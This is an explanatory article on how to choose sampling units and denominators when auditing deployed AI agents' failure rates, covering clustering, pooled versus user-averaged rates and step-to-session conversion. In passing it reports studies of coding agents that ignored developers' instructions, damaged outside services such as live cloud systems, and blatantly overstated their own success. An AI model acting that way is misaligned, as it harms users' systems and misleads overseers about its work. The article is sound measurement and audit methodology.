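# Choosing the Sampling Unit for AI Agent Failure Audits: Steps, Sessions, Users or Organizations

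## How agent logs are nested, and what an audit draws from them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command, opening a file or querying a database, and using each result to choose the next action. The software around the model logs this process. A failure audit uses these logs to estimate how often a deployed agent fails. A busy agent produces far more logs than anyone can read carefully, so the auditor takes a sample. A reader, either a person or a second language model, decides whether the agent failed in each sampled item, and the auditor calculates a failure rate and its margin of error from these verdicts.

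Even with a written rule for what counts as a failure, such as "the agent deleted a file the user had not asked it to delete", applied the same way to every item, an auditor must still choose what to sample. The log holds single actions, whole working sessions, people and companies, and the auditor could sample any of them. The choice changes what the failure rate means and how far off it could be by chance alone.

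### From steps to organizations

The smallest unit is the step, which is one call to the model together with any tool call the model makes. A turn is the series of steps from a user's message to the model's answer. In each step before the last, the model calls a tool, and the software adds the result to the model's context before running the model again. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents in daily use, calls a turn a request and groups requests into sessions. A session is one continuous trace of work in which each request inherits the context from earlier ones. This matters to an auditor because a misreading in the second turn can still cause errors in the ninth.

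Each session belongs to the user who started it, and each user belongs to an organization. Commercial agents already record this nesting in their logs. The table follows Anthropic's *Monitoring*, which documents the event log of Cowork, an agent in the company's desktop app.

| Level | What it is | How a Cowork log marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Step | One model call and the tool calls it makes | An API-request event and the tool events that go with it |
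| Turn | One user message and all the agent does until it stops | `prompt.id` |
| Session | One continuous trace of work | `session.id` |
| User | One account | `user.account_uuid` |
| Organization | The customer that holds the accounts | `organization.id` |

Real logs are messier than the table. A Cowork session that stops and later resumes keeps its `session.id`, so one session can stretch over days. Anthropic notes that on third-party deployments, the account and organization fields are missing and a different field identifies the user. Claude Tag, a version of the agent that answers in a team's Slack channels, works under one identity shared by the whole organization, so the user fields do not show who made each request. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a single tool call can start a subagent, whose own model calls and tool calls are nested under that call. An auditor counting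 steps has to decide whether to include them.

### What to draw, what to label, what to divide by

An auditor chooses which unit to draw at random from the log, which unit the reader judges, and which unit to count in the denominator of the published rate. It is easy to make one of these choices and assume that it settles the other two.

Survey statisticians have long distinguished a similar set of units. Statistics Canada's *3.2.1 Selection of a sample* gives the example of a survey of newborns in Edmonton, in which the agency might sample households, interview a parent, and publish figures about babies. An audit of agent logs is much the same, except that no one is interviewed, so the item that the reader labels takes the place of the parent.

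In an invented example, an auditor picks 40 users at random and collects all their sessions from one week, for a total of 500 sessions and 40,000 steps. A reader of the logs labels each session as failed or not and finds 30 failures. The auditor then divides the failures by the number of steps, much as road-safety statistics divide crashes by miles driven, and reports 0.75 failed sessions per 1,000 steps. The sampling unit is the user, the labelled unit is the session, and the unit in the rate's denominator is the step.

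The same 30 labels also give a session failure rate of 6%. If those failures came from ten of the 40 users, 25% of users had at least one failed session that week. These figures are all correct, but none is the share of steps that went wrong, because the reader didn't label individual steps. The sample contains 40,000 steps, but the audit made only 40 random draws, one for each user.

What the reader looks at can change the labels even when the rule stays fixed. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and planted faults in runs that had been correct, so the right label for all 400 runs was known. An automated judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with faults of four types that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the clean runs just as often, because it saw the same text for the faulty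 and clean versions. When Mohammadi instructed the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of those four types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. The scripted setting, with one planted fault per run, probably contributed to these perfect scores, but the difference between the two results is still a reason to be wary of judging whole sessions by how they end.

In a live system, the problem rate also depends on which flags count as problems. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), an evaluation method with several components flagged 55 of 107 sessions (51%), while the component that watches the agent's execution flagged only six (6%).

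It is often unclear which step in a failed run was the mistake. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested several automated judges on 57 recorded runs, made up of 47 failures and ten decoys. The two models that agreed most often picked the same step in 21 of the 57 runs, and all three main judges agreed exactly in three. Two human annotators agreed more often, with exact matches in 15 of 30 failed runs. Since a reader can be quite sure that a session failed but have little idea where, step labels and session labels are best treated as separate measurements.

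### Why the draw has to be random

A rate from a sample describes the whole log only if the auditor knows how items were selected. In a probability sample, as Statistics Canada defines it, every unit in the population has a known and positive chance of selection. The simplest kind, a simple random sample, gives every unit the same chance. The chances can also differ between units, as long as the auditor can adjust for the differences afterwards.

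*Trace2Eval* (2026) built a benchmark for coding agents, starting from 20,000 traces of real use in June and July 2026. The traces were drawn at random, with about the same number from each day, so a trace from a busy day was less likely to be chosen than one from a quiet day. Anyone who knows the daily totals can correct for this.

Complaints cannot be corrected this way. A complaint is filed when somebody notices a failure, cares enough to report it and knows where to write, and nobody knows how often all three happen together. The file also leaves out the sessions that went well, so it lacks the total needed to calculate a failure rate. Drug regulators have faced the same problem for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients, and FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* cautions that these reports cannot support an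 estimate of how often side effects occur. The number of reports also depends on publicity and on how many people take the drug.

The same holds for public collections of agent failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosed events involving AI agents. In 336 of them a generative system itself took the action, and 81 of those, or 24%, led to real harm. That share can't be read as the chance that an agent incident turns harmful, because it depends heavily on who happened to publish. It rose to 40% when the researchers left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records. Kumar and colleagues state that their registry has no deployment denominator and cannot yield failure rates. Like complaints, though, it can help an auditor decide what to look for. It holds 92 failures that no attacker provoked, a kind of event absent from the 1,054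 test cases of the security benchmark they compared it with.

### Standard error, interval and cluster

Even a random sample misses the true rate by some amount. Repeated samples would give slightly different rates, and the standard error measures how widely those rates would vary. A 95% interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) explains that of 20 intervals computed from 20 random samples, about 19 on average would contain the true value.

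If the 500 sessions had been a simple random sample of all sessions, the 6% failure rate would have a standard error of about 1.06 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 3.9% to 8.1%. That interval accounts only for sampling error, a limit that HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, explains for its own surveys in *Sampling errors and confidence intervals*. If someone reading the logs misses half of all failures, the interval will be narrow but centered on about half the true rate.

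In the example, though, the sessions came in 40 groups, one for each user, rather than individually. Statisticians call such a group a cluster, meaning a set of units that belong together and tend to resemble one another. In Statistics Canada's *3.2.2 Probability sampling*, the clusters are schools, where students play similar sports because they share facilities. The agency therefore advises surveying many small clusters rather than a few large ones.

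There is good reason to expect the same of agent users. One person tends to bring the agent the same kind of job in the same codebase, and if a company has misconfigured a tool, it may cause problems in every session there. The tenth session from such a user adds little to what the first nine showed. So 500 sessions from 40 users usually carry less information than 500 sessions from 500 users, and the interval of 3.9% to 8.1% is probably too narrow. The intraclass correlation measures how strong the likeness is, and the design effect measures how much it reduces precision.

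Accounting for nesting can widen an interval considerably. Kumar and colleagues first computed an interval for their 24% share of harmful records as if every record were independent, and got 20% to 29%. They then treated all records from the same website as one block, and the same records and labels gave an interval of 15% to 38%. Neither interval corrects for the fact that the registry is not a random sample of incidents.

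### How uneven the levels are

Clusters in agent logs vary greatly in size, which makes them harder to handle. The best public counts come from the TraceLab project at the University of Washington, which records the use of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The current release, on the SyFI lab's *SyFI TraceLab* page, covers 52 users, 8,058 sessions and 743,819 tool calls between September 2025 and July 2026. The project's paper uses an earlier release, with 43 users and 4,265 sessions. Both releases also count steps. The current one has 665,453, or about 1.1 tool calls per step, so the tool-call figures below are a fair guide to steps too.

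| Count per session | Mean | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, current release | 92.3 | 8 | 23 | 148 | 1,262 |
| Tool calls, earlier release | 101.4 | 8 | 25 | 176 | 1,438 |
| Requests, current release | 10.1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 161 |
| Requests, earlier release | 9.2 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 137 |

Dividing the current release's tool calls by its sessions gives 92.3, which matches the mean that the SyFI lab reports. Sessions are distributed similarly in the two releases. A typical session has one request and about two dozen tool calls, but a few very large sessions raise the mean number of tool calls to four times the median.

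The published percentiles imply that the shorter half of the sessions, with at most 23 calls each, hold no more than 12.5% of all tool calls, while the longest 1% hold at least 13.5%. An auditor who draws sessions at random will therefore see mostly short ones, and should expect about one session from the longest 1% in a sample of 100. An auditor who draws individual tool calls at random is about 55 times as likely to land in a given session of 1,262 calls as in a given session of 23.

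Zhu and colleagues collected the sessions from their own daily research and development work in the SyFI lab, and they concede that the patterns "reflect our particular projects and habits". A customer-service agent, or a coding agent at a bank, could have a much shorter tail or a longer one. The 52 users average 155 sessions each, which is plenty for studying how sessions vary, but the data cover only one organization, which is too few to study how organizations vary.

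## Choosing the rate that answers the audit's question

Suppose a company runs an agent for 1,000 users in 20 customer organizations, each with 45 light users and five heavy ones. In one month, the 900 light users start two sessions each, with ten steps per session, and 20% of those sessions fail. The 100 heavy users start 82 sessions each, with 50 steps per session, and 5% of those sessions fail. Every failed session contains exactly one failed step, and a failure in one session doesn't change the chance that the same user's next session fails. Someone has read the whole log and labelled it perfectly, so the figures have no sampling error.

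| | Users | Sessions | Steps | Failed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 900 | 1,800 | 18,000 | 360 |
| Heavy users | 100 | 8,200 | 410,000 | 410 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 10,000 | 428,000 | 770 |

An auditor could report any of five failure rates from this invented log.

| Rate | Working | Result | A decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed steps | 770 / 428,000 | 0.18% | Which single actions need approval |
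| Failed sessions, pooled | 770 / 10,000 | 7.7% | Whether to release a version |
| Failed sessions, user-averaged | (900 × 20% + 100 × 5%) / 1,000 | 18.5% | What a typical user meets |
| Users who ever had a failure | (324 + 98.5) / 1,000 | 42% | How many people a failure will reach in a month |
| Organizations that ever had a failure | 20 / 20 | Practically 100% | What a customer organization should expect |

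The pooled rate is the number of failed sessions divided by the total number of sessions. The user-averaged rate is the plain average of the 1,000 users' individual failure rates. The ever-failed rate is the share of users with at least one failure in the month. A light user's two sessions both succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so about 324 of the 900 light users have at least one failure. A heavy user's 82 sessions all succeed with probability 0.95^82, or only 1.5%, so nearly all of the 100 heavy users have at least one. An organization runs 500 sessions a month, and the chance that all of them succeed is far below one in a trillion.

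All five rates are correct, so a vendor could advertise 0.18% and a critic could report 42% without either misreading the log.

### Matching the rate to the decision

Approval rules determine which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's consent first. The burden of a rule is the number of requests people have to answer for each failure it stops, so it depends on the failure rate per step. If the agent asked before every step, users would face 428,000 requests a month, or 556 for each failure, even if they caught every one. But 2% of light users' steps fail, compared with 0.1% of heavy users' steps. Asking only light users would take 18,000 requests and could stop 360 failures, or one for every 50 requests. The overall rate of 0.18% doesn't show this difference because heavy users account for 96% of all steps.

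Even the light users' 2% may have too broad a denominator. Someone writing a rule about deleting files needs to know what share of deletions go wrong. Including thousands of harmless file reads lowers the rate without making any deletion safer.

A release decision usually depends on the total number of failures the version will cause. The pooled rate is the chance that a session drawn at random from the whole service fails, so multiplying it by the expected number of sessions gives the expected number of failures. That is 770 a month at present, or 1,540 if use doubles and the mix of users stays the same. Support tickets, refunds and repeated work tend to grow with that number.

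The user-averaged rate describes the service as its users experience it. Someone who picks a user at random, and then one of that user's sessions at random, has an 18.5% chance of picking a failure. No single user faces that rate, because nine in ten face 20% and the rest face 5%. If there's room for two numbers, those rates are more informative than their average.

For a customer organization, knowing that at least one failure is nearly certain is useful mainly for ruling out plans that depend on having none. The expected count is more useful. Each organization in the example should expect 38.5 failed sessions a month, with between 27 and 50 in about 95% of months. These numbers depend on the organization's mix of users. A new customer with 50 light users and no heavy ones would run 100 sessions and see about 20 fail. That 20% failure rate would be more than twice the pooled rate the customer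 may have read before signing the contract.

### Why an ever-failed rate needs a period

The ever-failed rate of 42% covers one month. Even if the agent and its users don't change their behavior, the rate depends on how long the auditor observes them.

| Period | Sessions per light user | Users who ever had a failure | Pooled session failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 1 | 27% | 7.7% |
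| One month | 2 | 42% | 7.7% |
| Two months | 4 | 63% | 7.7% |
| Three months | 6 | 76% | 7.7% |
| One year | 24 | 99.6% | 7.7% |

A user whose sessions each fail with probability *p* has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of at least one failure in *n* sessions. Because this chance rises with every session, an ever-failed rate is close to meaningless without a stated period, and rates for different periods can't be compared.

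Even over a fixed period, the share of users who meet a failure depends on how much they use the agent. If engineers halve the failure rate of every session, and users like the improved agent enough to run three times as many sessions, the share who meet a failure in a month rises from 42% to 52%. A rarely used product will look good on this measure. In the original deployment, 98.5% of heavy users meet a failure in a month, compared with 36% of light users, although a heavy user's session is only a quarter as likely to fail as a light user's.

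The ever-failed rate also depends on how the failures are distributed among users. If each user's sessions either all failed or all succeeded, the same 770 failures would affect only 185 users, or 18.5%. If the failures were spread as widely as possible, they would affect 460 users, or 46%. The step rate, pooled rate and user-averaged rate would be the same in both cases.

Published figures for one phenomenon can differ severalfold depending on whether they count messages or users. OpenAI, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but in about 0.07% of users active in a given week. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. These percentages measure signs of distress in people, not failure rates, since the chatbot may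 have responded well to any of those messages.

The user figures are seven and five times the message figures, though rounding could change these ratios a good deal because the numbers are so small. A user counts if any of their messages that week shows the sign, while all of their messages count in the denominator of the message rate. Over a month, the user figure would probably be higher.

OpenAI gave a third pair of rates, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, for suicidal planning or thoughts. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The threefold difference between the rates therefore reflects different definitions as well as different denominators.

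False alarms also inflate ever-failed rates. Suppose an agent never fails, but the automated judge reading its logs wrongly flags 1% of good sessions. The pooled rate would be 1% instead of 0, but the ever-failed rate among users with 82 sessions a month would be 56%. OpenAI makes a related point when it compares its own detection to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. An auditor publishing an ever-failed rate for a rare failure should have a person check every flag that puts a user into the numerator.

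The ever-failed rate also depends on who counts as a user. If another 500 people had accounts but started no sessions that month, dividing by 1,500 instead of 1,000 would cut the rate from 42% to 28%. OpenAI's phrase "users active in a given week" specifies which users it counts. The user-averaged rate always excludes people with no sessions, because they have no failure rate to average.

### When heavy users fail less often

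The pooled rate is 7.7% and the user-averaged rate is 18.5%, although both use the same 10,000 labels and the same definition of failure. They differ only in how they weight sessions. The pooled rate weights every session equally, so the heavy users, who are 10% of all users, supply 82% of the weight. The user-averaged rate weights every user equally, so each session from a light user has a weight of 1/2 and each session from a heavy user has a weight of 1/82.

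Statisticians call cluster size informative when outcomes depend on how many members a cluster has. Here the clusters are users and their members are sessions. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, distinguish two targets, which generally differ when cluster size is informative and are equal when it isn't. One describes "a typical member of a typical cluster", which here means a random session of a random user. The other describes all sessions, so each user counts in proportion to their number of sessions.

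In symbols, let *N* be a user's number of sessions and *p* that user's failure rate, and write E for an average over users. The user-averaged rate is E(*p*). The pooled rate is E(*Np*) / E(*N*). A little algebra gives the gap between them:

pooled rate − user-averaged rate = Cov(*N*, *p*) / E(*N*)

The covariance, Cov(*N*, *p*), is negative when people with more sessions have lower failure rates. In the invented deployment it is −1.08 and the average user has ten sessions, so the pooled rate is 10.8 percentage points lower than the average of users' rates. The pooled rate would be higher if heavy users failed more often, and the two rates would be equal if use and failure were unrelated, however unequal the use was. Averaging over the 20 organizations gives 7.7%, the same as pooling, because each runs 500 sessions with the same mix of users.

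It helps to ask why failure rates vary with how much people use an agent. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas noted in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* (2014) that dental patients with fewer teeth tend to have teeth in worse condition. Pooling all teeth gives little weight to the patients with the worst dental health, because they have few teeth left to count. Something similar could happen with an agent. Heavy users may have fewer failures per use because they have learned what to ask for, or because the agent suits their jobs. But some light users may have given up on the agent after it failed them twice.

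This last possibility is a good reason not to rely on the pooled rate alone. If half of the light users in the example left, the pooled rate would fall from 7.7% to 6.5% and the user-averaged rate from 18.5% to 17.3%, with no change in the agent. Both rates would look better because dissatisfied people had left, and they would also exclude anyone who left before the month began. An auditor who suspects this could follow everyone who started using the agent in a given month, including those who later stopped.

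Medical researchers have worked through the same choice for cluster-randomized trials, which assign treatments to whole groups, such as hospitals or villages. They call the quantity a study sets out to estimate its estimand. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary trial with three groups of ten people, where the treatment effect is 5, and three groups of 100, where it is 1. The average effect is about 1.4 over participants and 3 over groups.

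Kahan and colleagues choose between averages based on the program's purpose. If a hospital program aims to reduce deaths, the average over patients is of most interest, because it gives the effect on the population. If a program aims to stop doctors prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, the average over doctors may matter too, because the program targets doctors' habits, and each doctor has one set of habits regardless of how many patients they see. Almost the same reasoning applies to agent audits. An audit of damage should count sessions equally, because a deleted database harms someone no matter who owns it. To judge whether people can trust the agent with their work, it's more natural to count people equally.

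The pooled rate has other advantages. Hundreds of accounts that people opened once to try the product have little effect on it, though they can dominate a user average. It also gives weight to the people who depend on the agent most. But a single automated account that starts thousands of near-identical sessions can dominate the pooled rate, and a team can improve the figure by encouraging easy, repetitive use.

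The choice of rate can change a release decision. Suppose a new version of the invented agent lowers the failure rate for light users from 20% to 15% and raises it for heavy users from 5% to 7%. The user-averaged rate improves from 18.5% to 14.2%, while the pooled rate worsens from 7.7% to 8.4%. The agent now works better for 900 users and worse for 100, and it fails 74 more times a month. The company must decide whether that tradeoff is acceptable, and it needs both rates to see it.

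The two rates sometimes show the same change. If the new version had cut failures by two percentage points for everyone, both would have fallen by two points. Kahan and colleagues show that for a difference between two treatments, the two averages differ only when the effect varies with cluster size. For a single failure rate, they differ whenever the rate varies with cluster size. So the choice of average will often affect a before-and-after comparison less than it affects the headline rate. This doesn't hold for odds ratios, which can differ between the two averages even when the treatment has the same odds ratio in every cluster.

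Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, re-analysed a trial of blood-transfusion rules in six hospitals with 91 to 201 patients each. For five of 17 outcomes, the treatment effect averaged over patients differed by more than 10% from the effect averaged over hospitals. On a scale of how healthy patients felt, the two averages were 4.15 and 2.84 points, respectively. Both intervals were wide and included zero, so chance may account for part of the gap. But the gap generally grows as group sizes become more uneven. The largest hospital had only about twice as many patients as the smallest, while a heavy user in the invented deployment runs 41 times as many sessions as a light one.

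Another re-analysis, in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Blette and colleagues, 2024), produced odds ratios from 1.38 to 1.83 for the same trial, depending on the estimand. The lowest had a p-value of 0.17 and the highest 0.03, so the choice of estimand could determine whether the result counted as statistically significant. Weighting accounts for only part of that range, because the estimands also differed in whether they compared treatments within each group or across the whole trial. This is a good reason to write down the estimand before looking at the results, since an auditor who computes five rates and then picks one to publish will be tempted to pick the one that suits whoever is paying for the audit.

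The choice of software can also determine which rate is reported without the auditor noticing. Mixed-effects models, a standard tool for grouped data, give each cluster a weight that depends on its size and the intraclass correlation. Kahan and colleagues warn that when cluster size is informative, the result can be biased for both averages, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias. With the usual weights and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the estimate for the invented deployment would be about 12.7%. That is neither the chance that a random session fails nor the average user's failure rate, and it's hard to think of a decision that needs it. It is safer to calculate the pooled or user-averaged rate directly from the labels and account for the grouping when computing the interval.

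### Per day, per turn and per session

Hospitals have published several rates side by side for years. In *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) reviewed 795 patient records from three American hospitals for injuries that medical care had contributed to. They found at least one injury in 33.2% of admissions. Some patients had several, so there were 49 injuries per 100 admissions, or 91 per 1,000 patient-days. An admission is much like a session, and a patient-day is like a step, because each is a unit of exposure within the larger unit.

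The choice of rate has more serious consequences when someone wants to rank hospitals than when they report on a single set, where it might seem to affect only presentation. Gutierrez‐Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2026), in *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico Using the Institute for Healthcare Improvement*, applied the same review method to 3,354 hospital stays.

| Hospital | Patients with at least one injury | Injuries per 100 admissions | Injuries per 1,000 patient-days |
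|---|---|---|---|
| A (public, teaching) | 34.2% | 51.8 | 57.5 |
| B (public, non-teaching) | 43.3% | 62.5 | 86.9 |
| C (private) | 35.3% | 47.9 | 103.2 |

Hospital C had the fewest injuries per admission and the most per patient-day. Dividing the rate per admission by the rate per patient-day gives average stays of about 9.0 days in hospital A, 7.2 in B and 4.6 in C. Hospital C's daily rate was highest because its patients had nearly as many injuries during much shorter stays. A patient choosing where to have an operation would care more about the rate per admission, though the three hospitals may treat quite different patients. A manager deciding how many nurses a ward needs each day might prefer the rate per patient-day.

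A failure can add days or steps to the denominator of a failure rate, which makes the rate lower. Patients with injuries stayed longer, a median of seven days compared with four for those without. Long stays give more time for something to go wrong, but an injury can also prolong a stay, and the extra days lower the rate per day. Similarly, an agent that breaks a build and spends 60 steps repairing it adds one failure and 60 mostly successful steps to its log. An agent that is worse at repairs adds more of these steps, which lowers its failure rate per step.

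Real agent logs show a similar change. Developers can use a coding agent inside a code editor or from a command line, where they often give it larger jobs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these two settings in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories. A language model read each full session and picked out episodes in which a developer's correction showed that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. A second pass discarded almost half of these as unsupported, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

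The editor had 0.132 episodes per turn and the command line had 0.051, a ratio of 2.6. Per session, the ratio is only about 1.25. Tang and colleagues don't report this second ratio, but it can be calculated from their tables. Violations of an explicit instruction make up 32.26% of editor episodes, 49.49% of command-line episodes and 38.33% of all episodes, so about 35% of all episodes must come from the command line. That gives about 0.85 episodes for each of the 12,231 editor sessions and 0.68 for each of the 8,343 command-line sessions.

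Most of the difference between the ratios comes from session length. The median session has five user messages on the command line and three in the editor, and the longest 5% of sessions have at least 59 on the command line and 25 in the editor. A developer who wants to know how often to expect an interruption while typing messages would use the rate per turn, which is far worse for the editor. A developer who wants to know how much trouble to expect over a whole piece of work would use the rate per session, which is fairly close for the two. Both rates count episodes, and one session can hold several, so neither is the share of turns or sessions that failed. For the same reason, multiplying a failure rate per step by the number of steps in a session doesn't give the chance that the session fails.

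Tang and colleagues don't state whether their per-turn figure pools all turns or averages the rates of individual sessions, a choice like the one between pooled and user-averaged rates. They used a statistical test on "session-level measures", which suggests a rate for each session. But pooling is also plausible. If the figures pool turns, dividing the per-session rates by them gives means of about 6.5 messages per editor session and 13.3 per command-line session, which are plausible given the medians and the long tails. Neither check is conclusive. If short sessions have a higher rate of trouble per turn, the averaged figure would be higher than the pooled one, and the ratio of 2.6 could also change.

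The comparison has other limits. The two settings involve different agents and different kinds of task, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the editor itself. Counting corrections also misses errors that developers fix without comment. Tang and colleagues think this happens more often with small coding errors in the editor. If so, the true editor rates are higher than the published ones.

Counting only episodes in which the agent damaged something outside the project, such as a live cloud service, reverses the ranking. The published percentages imply about 34 of these episodes at the command line and 15 in the editor, or 4.1 against 1.2 per 1,000 sessions. The command line's rate is higher even per turn. The size of the gap is uncertain because the counts are small and the model's severity labels often differed from experts' labels. Still, a rate that mixes these episodes with thousands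 of misunderstandings about page layout would badly mislead someone writing approval rules for dangerous actions.

About 70% of the command-line sessions came from SWE-chat, a growing public collection of coding-agent logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the September 2026 version, which has almost 18,000 sessions. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, or 50% if interruptions are included. Yet 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for overall success.

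These figures differ partly because the denominator changes from turns to sessions. A user can correct an agent five times and still leave with working code. But the labels also measure different things. For pushback, a language model judged a single user message in light of the conversation before it. For success, a model rated the whole session with a summary of the agent's actions. A message such as "make the button smaller" may count as a correction even though the agent did nothing wrong earlier. To isolate the effect of the unit, Baumann and colleagues would have needed to apply one definition of failure at both levels.

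How a study defines failure affects the rate even when the denominator stays the same. Tang and colleagues found 0.051 episodes per turn in command-line logs, about a ninth of the pushback rate in SWE-chat, although the two sets of logs overlap. Their method requires quoted evidence of a real breakdown and can count several complaints about one problem as one episode.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), an analysis of 8,600 coding-agent sessions, counted only severe cases of an agent overstating its success, in which the false claim was blatant or had serious consequences. It found them in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. At that rate, an organization with 500 sessions a month would expect nine sessions with such a case, and would almost never have a month without one.

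Sessions missing from the log can also affect some rates more than others. The average success score in SWE-chat was 73.2, and Baumann and colleagues calculated how it would change if the dataset had missed sessions that users abandoned. If those made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would fall to 58.6. The pushback rate per turn would probably move much less, because a session abandoned after one message counts as a full session in the average success score but adds only one turn to the turn count.

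## Why a step failure rate does not give a session failure rate

A reader can judge one step in far less time than a whole session, so an auditor may be tempted to label a sample of steps and work out the session failure rate from those labels. The usual conversion applies the ever-failed formula to the steps of a session instead of the sessions of a user. If each of *T* steps fails with probability *e*, independently of the others, and a single failed step is enough to ruin the session, then:

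session failure rate = 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵀ

If each step has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that a 50-step session has no failed steps is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, so 39.5% of sessions fail. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that more than half of sessions fail at 69 steps, but they warn that this formula is only a baseline.

The formula assumes that steps fail independently, that any step failure makes the session fail, and that every step carries the same risk. The third assumption is false in the invented deployment, where 0.18% of all steps fail. With this overall rate, the formula predicts that 1.8% of the light users' ten-step sessions and 8.6% of the heavy users' 50-step sessions fail. The true figures are 20% and 5%. The prediction ranks the two groups in the wrong order because nearly all the steps behind the overall rate come from heavy users.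 Using each group's own step rate gives much closer figures of 18.3% and 4.9%, but an auditor can do this only for groups known in advance.

Variation in session length causes a similar error. If half of all sessions have ten steps and half have 158, the average is 84. At a step failure rate of 1%, the formula gives a session failure rate of 57% for an 84-step session, but the average over the two kinds of session is 45%. *T* is also not fixed before the session starts, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, as Wang and colleagues note.

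### Chained tasks that beat the prediction

Testing whether failures are independent requires an agent to do the same pieces of work both alone and in sequence. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), built at the software company Postman, has 13 simulated online services, called worlds. Each has up to 20 subtasks, such as renewing an expired login or collecting every page of a long list. An agent attempts each subtask on its own, then in chains that start at the first subtask and end at the second, the third and so on. A run passes only if the simulated service ends in the right state and every field of the agent's final answer is correct. Nineteen models attempted every subtask and chain five times.

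GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If failures were independent, it would have passed about 35% (0.949^20) of the 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. The 90% interval for that figure is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%, because only eleven worlds had all 20 subtasks, but even the lower end is above 35%.

The true gap may be larger still. No model passed the full chain in two of the eleven worlds, possibly because the instructions left out something that the grader checked. Without those two worlds, GPT-5.5's pass rate was 88.9%. Across all 19 models, the predicted pass rate for the remaining nine worlds was 41.4%, and the observed rate was 74.4%. Wan and colleagues calculated this prediction separately for each model and world so that differences in ability between models or in difficulty between worlds could not create the gap.

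They offer two explanations. The first is an artifact of the grading. In a chain, the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on, so an agent can fail or skip some of the others without being marked down. The second is that competence is correlated within a run. A model that completes a world's early subtasks tends to complete the later ones too, so its failures are concentrated in some runs.

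The benchmark can't separate these explanations, and the grading alone might explain the result. Passing runs on the full chains made a median of 14 tool calls, so many of them probably didn't work through all 20 subtasks. The pooled prediction of 41.4% corresponds to a success rate of about 95.7% per subtask. At that rate, a chain in which only six or seven subtasks counted toward the grade would pass about 75% of the time, even with no correlation between subtasks.

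There is also some evidence that failures cluster by world. Two of the nine worlds produced about three quarters of the failed runs, and about 92% of runs in the other seven passed, although every chain had the same nominal length. The result shows how inaccurate the formula can be when applied to work that looks like a simple sequence, but it doesn't prove that agents' errors are correlated.

Selective grading is also fairly realistic for an audit. If an agent botches a lookup it didn't need and then delivers the right report, the user has had a successful session. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and cites departures from it in both directions.

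### Which way correlation moves the rate

Contrary to Wan and colleagues, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that positively correlated errors make long tasks fail *more* often than independence predicts, and they give a mathematical bound to support this. Two steps that each fail 10% of the time are enough to test the claim, if we vary only how often the failures coincide.

| How the two failures are related | Both steps succeed | Exactly one fails | Both fail |
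|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Independent | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Perfectly correlated | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Perfect correlation between the failures of two steps raises the chance that both succeed from 81% to 90%. In general, that chance is (1 − *e*)² plus the covariance of the two failures, where *e* is the failure rate of each step, so any positive covariance raises it. The bound that Khanal and colleagues derive would cap the chance at about 75% under perfect correlation, below the true 90%.

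Their derivation starts correctly, by showing that correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps. But the average is 0.2 failures per session in every row of the table. If the variance grows while the average stays the same, some sessions must have more failures and others must have none.

The same thing happens in longer sessions when some are harder than others. Suppose sessions have 50 steps and the overall step failure rate is 1%, but steps never fail in nine out of ten sessions and fail 10% of the time in the rest. Almost all of the harder sessions fail, so about 10% of sessions fail overall, compared with 39.5% if step failures were independent.

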